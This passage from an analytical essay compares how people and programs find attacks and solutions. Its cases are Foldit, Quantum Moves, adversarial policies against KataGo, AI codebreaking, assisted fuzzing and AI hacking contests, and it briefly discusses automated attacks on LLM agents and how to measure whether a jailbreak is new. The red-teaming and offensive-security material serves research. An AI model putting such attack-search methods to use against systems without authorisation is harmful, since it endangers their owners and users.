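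Separating R from T lets us say why a search is failing. If nothing in C is valuable under E, the searcher needs a new R, and no change of strategy will help. Someone rearranging dominoes is in this position. If C contains something valuable but T never reaches it, a new T is enough. Wiggins compares an expert organist who can harmonise a tune at sight in the style of Bach with a student who struggles to do it. They share the rules of harmony and differ only in technique.

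An attacker that sees only failures can't easily tell which of these problems it has. The model doesn't fully solve this either, because the searcher needs at least one valuable concept to steer towards in order to improve T. Wiggins sees no clear way to pick one automatically, except at random or with an "oracle", such as an exhaustive search or a human user.

Wiggins then observes that R and T are expressions in some language, so they can be the candidates in another search. This upper search has its own rules, strategy and evaluation. Under that evaluation, a new pair of rule sets is valuable if the lower search, run with that pair, finds something new that is valuable according to E. Wiggins therefore treats transformational creativity as exploratory creativity at the level of the rule sets.

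This weakens Boden's ranking. A change to R might admit only one more concept, of no great interest, while exploration within the old rules might find something extraordinarily hard to reach. *A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012) fills several gaps in the upper level but has the same difficulty. In Ritchie's version, a revised system counts as a transformation even if its set of acceptable concepts differs from the old one by a single element, so limiting the word to radical change requires a further condition. Ritchie also leaves open whether real programs would have two levels or whether the levels are only a way of describing them.

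The two activities do not differ sharply in kind, but the upper search takes far more computation. To evaluate one candidate, an attacker has to run a whole lower search. At 800 queries per run, the limit for the evolutionary attacker on AgentDojo, comparing 100 framings would take 80,000 queries for a single scenario. The upper search also has little to guide it, because most new framings lead to no successes and so score about the same. The agent in *Claudini* faced a similar problem, since it had to run a complete attack to judge each new algorithm. Somebody also still has to supply the language in which the upper search writes its rules. In the chessboard work, people did this by moving from resolution to PR.

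Language models make the formal boundary harder to apply. Nearly every input is already in a model's C, so the model would almost never need to change R, even to reach attacks it has no realistic chance of writing. It seems better to define a framing shift by its effect on probabilities, as a change in description that makes some successful candidates reasonably likely to appear within the query budget when they were very unlikely to before.

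This makes framing shifts a matter of degree, and dependent on the searcher. Producing a fake system log would be a shift for a fuzzer but is an ordinary mutation for a language model. The usual division of labour, in which machines search locally and people change the framing, therefore can't be permanent, because some of what used to require a shift becomes local search whenever programs get better at proposing candidates. But an attacker who gives up on recognising distorted letters with software and pays people to read CAPTCHAs has still made a shift that no improvement to the recogniser would have produced.

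The model allows more than one party to do the reframing. Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) extend it to people and computers that create together, either by taking turns on the same work or by doing separate tasks. Mulla and colleagues recommend separate tasks, with strategy left to people and execution to programs. The swapping proof came about more by taking turns. A strict division might have missed it, because the clue was in the output of the program that was supposed to be doing the routine part.

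### Measuring semantic novelty

A framing shift usually can't be observed, because it happens in someone's head or inside a model. Researchers can examine the resulting attack and ask whether it contains a new idea or only new wording. They also need to say to whom the idea is new. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. The evolutionary attacker's poems and encodings were, at most, new to the attacker.

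The simplest measure is wording distance, such as the share of words one must change to turn one text into another. For the chessboard, the advice "count the squares of each colour" differs from "count the squares of each row" in one word out of six, a distance of about 17%. Yet the first leads to the colour proof and the second is the start of Winograd's. Wording distance can also be large when the underlying idea is the same. If 32 men and 30 women come to a dance where every couple consists of a man and a woman, two of the men will have no partner. This is the colour proof again, with almost no words in common.

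Embedding distance is meant to deal with this problem. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between lists u and v is often calculated as

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is zero when they point in the same direction. But similarity of meaning includes similarity of topic. An embedding would probably put the dance far from the dominoes, although the reasoning is identical, and put the two chessboard proofs close together, because both are about dominoes, rows of squares and impossibility. In the same way, an old jailbreak moved to an unusual setting could look new, and a new one about a familiar subject could look old.

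Technique labels come closer to capturing semantic novelty. A person or a model sorts the attacks into families that work for the same reason and counts the families. The count depends on the list of labels. If the list has one entry for "counting arguments", both chessboard proofs fall under it and the second adds nothing new. If it has separate entries for "colouring arguments" and "pairing arguments", the dance counts as a new technique. Labels work worst for an idea that nobody has seen before, because the list has no entry for it and a hurried labeller will put it under the nearest existing one. A program rewarded for diversity can exploit the weaknesses of whichever measure sets the reward.

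A more direct test is to change the problem and see which arguments still work. If we remove four white squares from a full chessboard instead of two, the colour proof still applies, because 28 white squares can't pair off with 32 black ones. The dance argument also works, because with 32 men and 28 women, some men still have no partner. Winograd's argument no longer gives a contradiction, because it shows only that the number of dominoes must be even, and this board needs 30. The colour proof and the dance therefore share an idea that Winograd's proof lacks, regardless of how they are worded.

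For attacks on a real system, the equivalent is to fix the weakness that one attack is thought to exploit and then rerun the others. Those that stop working probably depended on the same weakness, and any that still work are more likely to be new. This takes more queries than comparing texts and requires a target that the tester can modify. The tester also has to guess why the original attack worked and make the fix narrow enough not to block unrelated attacks.

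## Puzzle games, Go and codebreaking: tests of human insight beside a computer

In the work on the mutilated chessboard, people and a solver built on each other's results, but nobody measured how well either would have done alone. Puzzle games allow that comparison because players and programs can work on the same problem and be scored the same way. Although most of these problems aren't attacks, the search has the same parts as an adversarial one: candidates, a scorer, and changes that may or may not help.

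### Foldit

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, predicts that shape by searching through possible shapes and calculating the energy of each. The real shape almost always has a lower energy than the wrong ones, so energy is a reliable way to score them. The search is hard because even a small protein can vary in about a thousand ways, and because atoms repel each other strongly when they come too close, so many routes to a better shape pass through much worse ones.

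The laboratory borrowed time on volunteers' home computers, where a screen saver showed the protein folding. Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that some volunteers wrote in to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. Baker and a computer scientist then had the idea of turning the project into an online game, Foldit.

A Foldit player sees the protein in three dimensions, with markers for clashing atoms, empty cavities and exposed parts that should be buried. The player can pull on the chain, rotate a section, freeze a part in place or attach virtual rubber bands. The program then does the local minimisation. One button makes it follow the energy gradient downhill, and another makes it try different arrangements of the side chains. Lower energy earns more points. Mulla and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for red-teaming, in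 which people choose the strategy and programs carry it out.

In results from 2010, Foldit's developers compared players with Rosetta's best automated method on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Both sides began from the same models, and the developers judged each side by how closely its best-scoring answer matched the real structure. Players did better on five proteins, about equally well on three and worse on two, though Rosetta's answers for those two were also basically wrong.

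Players beat Rosetta most clearly when the starting model had two neighbouring strands swapped. To correct this, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which made the score far worse, and then rebuild it. The best player accepted the bad scores because the correction looked likely to improve the score later. The resulting model was typically within 1.4 ångströms of the real structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), while Rosetta's was 4.5 away. Only 8% of players managed the correction.

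Rosetta generated some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high. So the players' advantage came less from proposing the right candidates than from keeping ones that looked unpromising. A program could in principle do this too, for instance with a grid like the one in MAP-Elites, which protects dissimilar candidates. The players also needed visible mistakes to correct, so they had trouble when the puzzle started from a fully stretched-out chain, which has none.

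### Players who wrote their own algorithms

Foldit later let players save sequences of moves as "recipes" and share them. *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) covers three and a half months in which 721 players ran recipes 158,682 times. The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, accounted for 24,273 of those runs.

Blue Fuse temporarily changes the score by turning down the repulsion between atoms, so the chain can collapse into a compact shape even if some atoms overlap. It then turns the repulsion back up, which forces the overlapping atoms apart. Repeating this cycle moves the protein out of local optima. Over the same period, scientists in Baker's laboratory had developed Fast Relax, a then-unpublished method that also repeatedly lowers and raises the repulsion.

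Khatib and colleagues tested the methods on 6,758 structures from 62 proteins. Blue Fuse was more efficient than the older Rosetta method, in use since 2002, but less efficient than Fast Relax. They also rebuilt Fast Relax with only the simplified tools available in the game. This version performed worse than Blue Fuse on runs shorter than 200 seconds, and players ran Blue Fuse for 122 seconds on average.

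This is good evidence that people without scientific training can invent a search method comparable to an expert one. However, earlier methods had already softened the repulsion, and only the repeated cycle was new. Blue Fuse was also adapted from another player's recipe. It spread by word of mouth, and players made many modified versions of it. They were in effect running an evolutionary search over algorithms, much as the agent in *Claudini* later did when it recombined published attacks.

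Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that could produce a top model without a person deciding when and where to use it. Eight years later, the winning players in *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* still started by folding proteins by hand and ran recipes towards the end.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, removed most of the players' advantage in predicting structures. It is a neural network trained on known proteins, and it predicts many protein shapes from their amino acid sequences about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. The players were good at steering a search through poorly scoring structures, and AlphaFold made most of that search unnecessary rather than doing it better.

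Foldit had already begun to move from predicting the shapes of existing proteins to having players design new ones. According to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, the developers tested 146 of the players' best designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded properly. More recently, players have been correcting errors in protein structures that scientists determined by experiment. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, from 2025, reports that the players improved these structures, so people still have a role in the field even though computers now outperform them at prediction.

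### Quantum Moves and the broken baseline

Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University, seemed to extend Foldit's success to physics. In its best-known level, Bring Home Water, the player uses a movable laser beam (an optical tweezer) to fetch an atom and carry it to a target. The atom appears on the screen as liquid in a dip, and the player tries to move it quickly without leaving it sloshing. Scores run from 0 to 1, and high scores are harder to get when less time is allowed.

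In 2016 the game's developers reported in *Nature* that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. They also used the players' solutions to design a new algorithm, which they said beat the established ones.

The physicist Sels (2017) showed in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* that a very simple local search could solve the level. The search divides the journey into short time steps, 40 in one example, and gives the tweezer a random position at each. It then takes the steps in random order, tries all 128 allowed positions for each and keeps the best, repeating this until no change improves the score. One round took a few seconds on a laptop, and many of the 100 random starts in the example settled after about four rounds. All 100 ended with almost the same score. The developers' best algorithm had needed about 740 million trials.

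Sels also explained why the players had done fairly well. Quantum effects hardly matter in this level, so carrying the atom as if it were water is close to the best strategy.

Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, confirmed the result and found that two other standard algorithms also beat every player. One was the Krotov method, which the developers had used as the basis for the program that lost to the players. It was unclear why their version did so much worse.

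The developers eventually provided their code, and Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, traced the whole problem to one wrong sign. The program was supposed to adjust the tweezer's strength to increase the score, but it did the opposite, gradually switching the tweezer off so that it could no longer carry the atom. The developers had run the program from almost 2,000 random starts, at about six hours each. With the sign corrected, it beat all the players. Grønlund also found that the developers had refined the players' solutions with a different algorithm, so the players and the program had not received the same help.

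*Nature* retracted the paper on July 22, 2020, at its authors' request. An editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* quotes them as saying that the coding error invalidated the quantitative results. In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team behind the game admits it compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". After the correction, the algorithm alone did about as well as players and computer working together.

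How much we learn from a human victory over a program therefore depends on how good the program is. A fair test should include several standard algorithms and give them the same refinement and comparable numbers of tries. Someone should also check what the losing program is doing. Grønlund points out that a simple plot of the tweezer's strength would have revealed the error. The risk of missing a bug is greatest when the program's failure is the exciting result, because its programmers then have less reason to suspect one.

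### What the players did contribute

The same team made a more careful comparison with a sequel, Quantum Moves 2, and entirely new code. In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) started an optimiser from players' attempts and compared these with random starting points.

Bring Home Water has two good strategies. The tweezer can start in front of the atom and pull it straight towards the target, or start behind it and briefly pull it the wrong way, so that it swings back with extra speed. The second strategy is faster, although the atom travels further. A standard gradient method called GRAPE never found the faster strategy in more than 20,000 solutions from random starts, but it did when it started from players' attempts. The simple local search that Sels had used also found the faster strategy very efficiently from random starts, so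 that method did not require the players' attempts.

Part of what looked like the players' insight was smooth movement, which a programmer could add without their help. A random start puts the tweezer in an unrelated position at every tiny time step, so the chance that it stays behind the atom for long enough is less than one in 10¹⁷. A person's cursor moves smoothly and can easily stay there. When Jensen and colleagues tried random starts that held still for longer stretches, GRAPE found the faster strategy up to about 3.5% of the time, compared with about 13% from the players' attempts at the same duration. They expect random starts made of sloping lines to do much better.

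On one of the other two levels, GRAPE reached the same best strategy from players' attempts as from random starts, and Sels's method did poorly. On the remaining level, each kind of start did better at certain durations, and Sels's method failed. Only GRAPE with players' starting points did roughly as well as any other combination on all three levels. The players' attempts provided reasonable first guesses on several kinds of problem without an expert having to tailor them. That is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the 2016 paper claimed.

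The players may not deserve all the credit for those guesses either. The ScienceAtHome team suggests that players of a related game did well because the interface made a different kind of exploration "the obvious thing to try out". If so, it was largely the designers who changed the framing, by turning equations into a task about carrying water.

### A program finds the idea and a person learns it

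In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, which plays far better than any person and was the strongest freely available Go program when they began. This was an adversarial search in which KataGo was the target, ways of playing were the candidates and the result of the game was the main score.

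An untrained attacker loses practically every game against KataGo, so wins and losses give it almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. When planning its moves, the attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo usually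 estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The ring, or cyclic, attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without look-ahead. KataGo's look-ahead is measured in visits, the number of steps its search takes before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is stronger than the best human players, but the attack still won 95.7% of games. Against the unpatched version with ten million visits, it won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker.

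Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before the attacking program found it. People still had a large influence on the search, because they arranged the sequence of opponents and blocked the first exploit. Blocking a known attack is a simple way to push an automated search towards a new technique, even when the person doesn't know what that technique will be.

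A Go expert on the team then studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without computer help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

The attacking program transferred much less well. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained on. The human and machine games aren't strictly comparable, but a person seems to have extracted the general idea from moves that the program had fitted closely to KataGo. The person did not think of the attack but understood it well enough to reuse it elsewhere, which is an important human contribution that the usual account leaves out.

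### Defending against the ring attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Wang and colleagues' original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New attackers defeated all three defences.

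| Defence | Type of new attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the same line of attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
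| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder to mount, and more look-ahead sometimes helped a great deal. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. But each defender mainly learned to resist the variants it had seen and did not learn the general idea, which amateur players grasp easily.

The attackers also found few new kinds of attack after their first discovery. Most of the reliable new attacks were ring attacks with a different shape, size or inner group of stones. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. To encourage variety, the researchers had started this attacker from an early stage of training, before it had learned the ring attack. The attacker in the fourth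 row started from the same point but still arrived at the ring attack. Starting from an earlier stage can help a search find a new technique, but the search may still return to a strong existing one.

### From the Zodiac cipher to the ciphers of 2026

Codebreaking is another adversarial search. The target is a cipher, each candidate is a possible way of decoding it, and the score depends on whether the decoded text reads like real language. Computing resources are the only limit on the number of guesses, because a codebreaker working from a written message can't be locked out.

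The Zodiac Killer murdered at least five people in northern California in the late 1960s and sent coded messages to newspapers. A couple who enjoyed puzzles solved the first within days of its publication. The second, which has 340 characters, remained unsolved for 51 years, until Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke worked out that it combined two methods, as they describe in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024). Homophonic substitution uses several symbols for the same letter, which hides how common each letter is, and transposition reorders the letters.

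A program can solve a substitution cipher by hill climbing, changing the letter that one symbol stands for and scoring how much the text looks like English. But when the letters are also in the wrong order, even the correct substitution produces gibberish, so the score no longer guides the search. The three codebreakers reframed the problem and supplied guesses about the order, but they could make a great many wrong guesses only because software tested each one quickly.

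By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose AI models were also choosing the hypotheses. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account from Crypto Cellar Research, a website that publishes unbroken messages from the German Enigma machine. Carter Leffer asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to see whether it could break any of them. The model picked the message it considered most promising and suspected that its text was related to another message on the site. After trying many approaches, it settled on a repeated place name as its crib, which is a guess at some of the words in the original. It then wrote software versions of the Enigma machine and the bombe, the device wartime codebreakers used to test cribs, and found the key.

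The news agency AFP reported a similar success in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026). Carter Church took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded letter written in 1809 on Napoleon's orders. Amateur and professional codebreakers called AI a "turning point", but some had mixed feelings because it now solves long-standing puzzles too easily.

Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and comments that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. This describes the last stage of the Enigma work well but leaves out the choice of message and crib, the kinds of decision that people made in the Zodiac case. The model used an old codebreaking method, guessing the contents of one message from another, but it recognised without a hint where that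 method would work.

These successes are also hard to compare with a human baseline. How long a cipher stayed unsolved depends on how many people tried it as well as how hard it was. The Zodiac cipher was famous and attracted many attempts, whereas an obscure letter in an archive may have received very little attention. A model that solves such a letter in six hours has done something useful, but the result doesn't show how long a skilled person with good software would have taken.

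People still decided to attack these ciphers and set the models to work. They had also found and copied out the messages, which the models needed to start. Most of this was labour and judgement, and in the Enigma case Leffer's instruction contained no idea about how to break the message.

Someone also has to judge whether a solution is right. With a long message and a fairly rigid cipher such as Enigma, a wrong key will almost never produce readable German, so a readable result is strong evidence that the key is correct. A very short message can have several readable solutions if the decoding rules are loose enough. The 370-year-old cipher consists of only two lines of numbers, and an early commenter on Schneier's post linked to a purported refutation of the solution. Choosing between rival readings requires evidence from outside the cipher, such as what its author was likely to write.

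## Assisted fuzzing: how a person redirects a stalled search

People who fuzz software rarely have to argue about whether a find is real, as codebreakers sometimes do, but they have difficulty before anything has crashed, when the fuzzer needs some other sign that it is getting closer to a flaw. Most modern fuzzers use code coverage, a record of which parts of the program have run. Coverage stops helping when the next step towards a flaw leaves it unchanged, and a person can help at that point.

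### How coverage guides the search

A coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and a copy of the program with extra instructions that record which code runs. It then mutates a saved input and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer stores the mutated input as a find. If the program doesn't crash but reaches new code, the fuzzer saves the input for further mutation, and otherwise it discards it.

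Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) give two tiny programs that show how much a fuzzer's progress depends on the way the target is written. Both crash on the input "MAZE". One checks a letter at a time and enters new code after each correct letter, so the fuzzer can save an input that starts with M, build on it to get MA, and so on. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the four letters takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries if the fuzzer changes only the next letter each time. The other program compares the whole word at once. "MAZD" produces the same coverage as "QQQQ", so the fuzzer has to get all four letters right in a single try, a chance of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At a thousand runs per second, finding the crash takes about one second in the letter-by-letter program and about 50 days in the whole-word program.

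Real programs contain many such checks. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) singles out magic numbers, which are fixed bytes that identify a file format, and checksums, which are numbers calculated from the rest of the file so that the program can detect damage. Nearly any change the fuzzer makes leaves the checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file before running the code that might contain flaws. Automatic ways round these checks exist, but Aschermann and colleagues note that the usual ones need a lot of computing and often the program's source code.

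### Seeds from strangers

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the US military's research agency, DARPA, fully automatic systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws and broke fewer than a quarter of the programs. Some of the systems then competed against human teams, where they struggled with programs whose logic they could not analyze. But in *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) report that the systems did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs, and describe a system they built around that observation.

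They started from Mechanical Phish, one of the contest entries. Its fuzzer starts with a single seed, the word "fuzz". When the fuzzer stalls, a component called Driller traces a saved input through the program, collects the conditions the program checked, and calculates a new input that reverses the result of one of those checks. This technique, called symbolic execution, gets past many checks that random changes can't. But it makes small detours from a path the fuzzer has already found, and it can't aim for a goal such as winning a game.

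HaCRS, the human-assisted version, brings in people at this point by posting small jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for short paid tasks. A worker gets a brief description of the program, a terminal to use it in, records of earlier sessions, some suggested inputs, and a list of messages that the program can print but has not printed yet. The job is to make the program do something new, and a running score shows how much new code the worker has reached. The worker's input becomes a seed for the fuzzer to mutate. HaCRS also makes the fuzzer's own inputs as readable as possible and shows them to later workers as examples.

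The design also allows for expert hackers, but the experiment included none. It used just over 300 Mechanical Turk workers, who cost about $2,000 in all, and five computer science students who could program but did not know program analysis. The targets were 85 of DARPA's contest programs, chosen because a person could type their input and read their output.

| Who searched | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median code coverage |
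|---|---:|---:|
| Workers alone | 0 | 47.19% |
| Workers and students | 1 | 47.19% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 42.87% |
| Fuzzer and Driller | 36 | 44.91% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52.38% |
| Fuzzer, Driller and people | 56 | 53.45% |

The workers typically reached more code than the fuzzer did but didn't crash any programs. With their seeds, the fuzzer crashed 20 more programs than it did without them. This gain was the same whether or not Driller was running, and Driller added eight crashed programs with or without human help, so people and Driller probably got the fuzzer past different obstacles.

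The case studies show how the workers used knowledge that the software lacked. One program takes pizza orders and requires the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52% of its code, compared with 19% for the automatic methods. Another program stores song lyrics and rejects certain words, and it has a flaw that appears when someone enters enough words that nearly match the forbidden ones. It prints a depressing message when it starts, which led the workers to type gloomy words, while the automatic methods produced gibberish. Both sets of inputs covered about the same amount of code, but when the researchers ran AFL for an hour from each set, it found the flaw only when it started from the workers' inputs.

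That last comparison is the best evidence that the workers contributed something other than labour, because the fuzzer had the same time in both runs and coverage was no higher. But calling it "insight" is generous, because nobody on Mechanical Turk understood the flaw or was looking for one. They knew how to order a pizza and what a calculator is for, and almost anyone else could have taken their place. Typing a sensible order was ordinary for a worker, but it was a framing shift for the fuzzer, which would have needed an enormous number of tries to produce one. The only find that looks like a person working out an attack came from the students, who crashed a small arithmetic program without the fuzzer by giving a variable a blank name.

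It is harder to say how much of the overall gain came from the number of helpers, because none of the six set-ups spent the workers' pay on extra computing instead. The interface also contributed to the gain, since its suggestions and hints roughly doubled the number of useful inputs that people produced, and nearly tripled it on programs whose purpose was hard to guess. The gain also depended on choosing programs that make sense to people. On six that required technical knowledge and did nothing a layperson would recognise, adding human help to plain fuzzing left coverage at 17.46%, while adding Driller raised it to 41.88%.

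A person can also redirect a fuzzer by fixing the flaws it has already found. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe how an analyst found the Stagefright flaws in Android's multimedia library by running AFL, collecting the crashes, fixing the flaws behind them, and running it again, so that each round went deeper. Similarly, after the KataGo researchers blocked the first exploit, their attacking program learned the ring attack.

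### Telling the fuzzer what counts as progress

The HaCRS workers gave a fuzzer better starting inputs. IJON, which a group at Ruhr University Bochum released in 2020, lets a person change what the fuzzer counts as progress.

A fuzzer can stall on a program that contains a maze. Each letter of the input moves a player up, down, left or right, walls block the player, and reaching the goal crashes the program. Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIJon* that a fuzzer runs the code for all four directions and for hitting a wall almost immediately. After that, getting closer to the goal adds no coverage. If the goal is 30 steps away along a single route and the input has exactly 30 moves, only one of the 4³⁰ possible sequences reaches it, or about one in a billion billion.

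With IJON, a programmer adds one line inside the loop:

`IJON_SET(hash_int(x, y));`

This combines the player's two coordinates into one number and reports it to the fuzzer, which then treats each new square as if it were new code and saves any input that gets one square further. If the fuzzer always worked on its furthest input and changed only the next move, it would need about four tries per step, or 120 in total. A real fuzzer wastes many more tries on old inputs and irrelevant changes, but it can now progress one small step at a time.

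Other annotations suit other programs. RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the project's code page, lists ones that reward the fuzzer for raising a value, lowering it, or bringing a piece of text closer to another. In Super Mario Bros., which IJON's developers used as a showpiece, the player has to keep moving right, so Mario's distance is a natural value to raise. With annotations, the fuzzer finished levels much faster than plain AFL. On programs from DARPA's contest, IJON found ten flaws that AFL and three more advanced tools had missed. AFL's successor, AFL++, now has an IJON feature, and docs.rs' *afl 0.18.1*, the documentation for a fuzzing package, includes a 31 by 31 maze to test it.

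The person who writes the line has to recognise that the player's position matters, but doesn't have to supply an attack or know the way through the maze. Kaplan and Simon took this step for their subjects when they printed "bread" and "butter" on the chessboard. Writing the line takes very little typing but a fair amount of understanding, so it comes closer to creativity in the narrow sense than anything the Mechanical Turk workers did.

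### A language model writes the annotations

Vadayath and colleagues tested whether that step needs a person. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the code of the Mario program and asked for annotations that would help a fuzzer complete levels. They then ran the fuzzer on 28 levels, three times per level with the model's annotations and three times with those of IJON's developers. It finished 18 levels with either set. It was faster with the model's annotations on nine of these and with the developers' on the other nine, and the average ratio of solving times was 0.96. Three runs per level is not many, and the developers' annotations had been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. Even so, GPT-4.1 is old by now, and it could evidently do the task.

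Annotations made less difference on real software, whether people or the model wrote them. Vadayath and colleagues used Magma, a benchmark of 138 known flaws planted in nine widely used programs and libraries. They took the 72 flaws whose code AFL++ could reach within a day and annotated the surrounding code. In 24 hours, AFL++ triggered 38 of these flaws without annotations, 37 with people's annotations and 34 with the model's. The annotations sped up some discoveries by about a third on average and delayed others.

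They traced the problem to how the fuzzer divides its time. An annotation makes many more inputs count as new, so the fuzzer saves them and keeps returning to that part of the program, even after it has found the flaw there. The fuzzer first triggered one flaw in LibTIFF, an image library, after running the code around it 4 million times. By the end of the day, it had run that code almost 64 million times, although there was nothing left to find there. In OpenSSL, an encryption library, an annotation raised the number of visits to one spot from about 18 million to more than a billion. The fuzzer visited another flaw about half as often as before and took hours longer to trigger it.

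Vadayath and colleagues also made 15 copies of the database program SQLite, each annotated for a single flaw, and the results still did not improve consistently, so competition between annotations isn't the whole explanation. RUB-SysSec recommends running IJON beside ordinary fuzzers, which can pick up a solution and ignore the intermediate inputs, but the Magma tests already used this setup.

The test probably makes annotations look worse than they are, because it kept only flaws whose code plain AFL++ had reached. This left out many places where a fuzzer is stuck and a hint would help most, which is the kind of problem IJON succeeded on. A better measure of progress seems to help a great deal when the existing measure is holding the search back, but it can be a distraction otherwise. Telling these cases apart takes further judgement, which the annotations don't supply.

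The researchers also gave the model a list of the functions that contained the planted flaws, so it did not decide where to look. In ordinary use, that list would have to come from another program or from a person. *Following Dragons* (2026) proposes extracting guidance for the fuzzer from the comments that developers make when they review one another's code. The insight still comes from people, but they don't have to provide anything new.

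Fuzzing also needs seeds and a harness, a small program that feeds each input to the code under test. Vadayath and colleagues used the seeds and harnesses supplied with the benchmark. People used to prepare both, but they are ordinary data and code, so a language model that can annotate a game can attempt them too.

### Agents that read the code

A language model can also search without a fuzzer. It can read the comparison with "MAZE" in the second of Li and colleagues' programs and enter that word. An agent built on such a model reads the source code for possible flaws and writes inputs or small programs to test for them. It does not depend on coverage, so it does not stall for the same reason a fuzzer does.

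These agents have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Such a model would presumably have little trouble with the pizza menu and the lyrics program, since its training text covers pizza and it can recognise a list of forbidden words. In 2017, 300 strangers supplied that knowledge.

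Hacking contests compare AI with people more directly. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training and competition company, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the AI teams. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams' solving rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, but a human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

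The last figure may mean that experts have something the machines lack, but it may also reflect the number of teams. There were 958 human teams and 120 AI teams, so the best human team would have an advantage even if the two groups were equally good on average. The falling ratio near the top is more informative, because it suggests that agents help average hackers more than excellent ones.

The results of the company's larger 2026 contest, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, don't separate the contributions of people and machines, because the strongest teams used both. Agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams but produced only 4.2% of all submitted solutions. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, and 15 teams completed every challenge, up from two. The challenges, entrants and tools also changed, so, as Pogorelec points out, nobody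 can say how much of the difference came from AI.

### A network with no planted way in

Most hacking tests contain a route that somebody planted, so a person has already done part of the thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a test without a planted route. The test, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences, designed with the security firm SpecterOps and based on recommended practice. An attacker starts with access to the network but no account on the company's systems, and has to recover the research division's scrambled administrator password.

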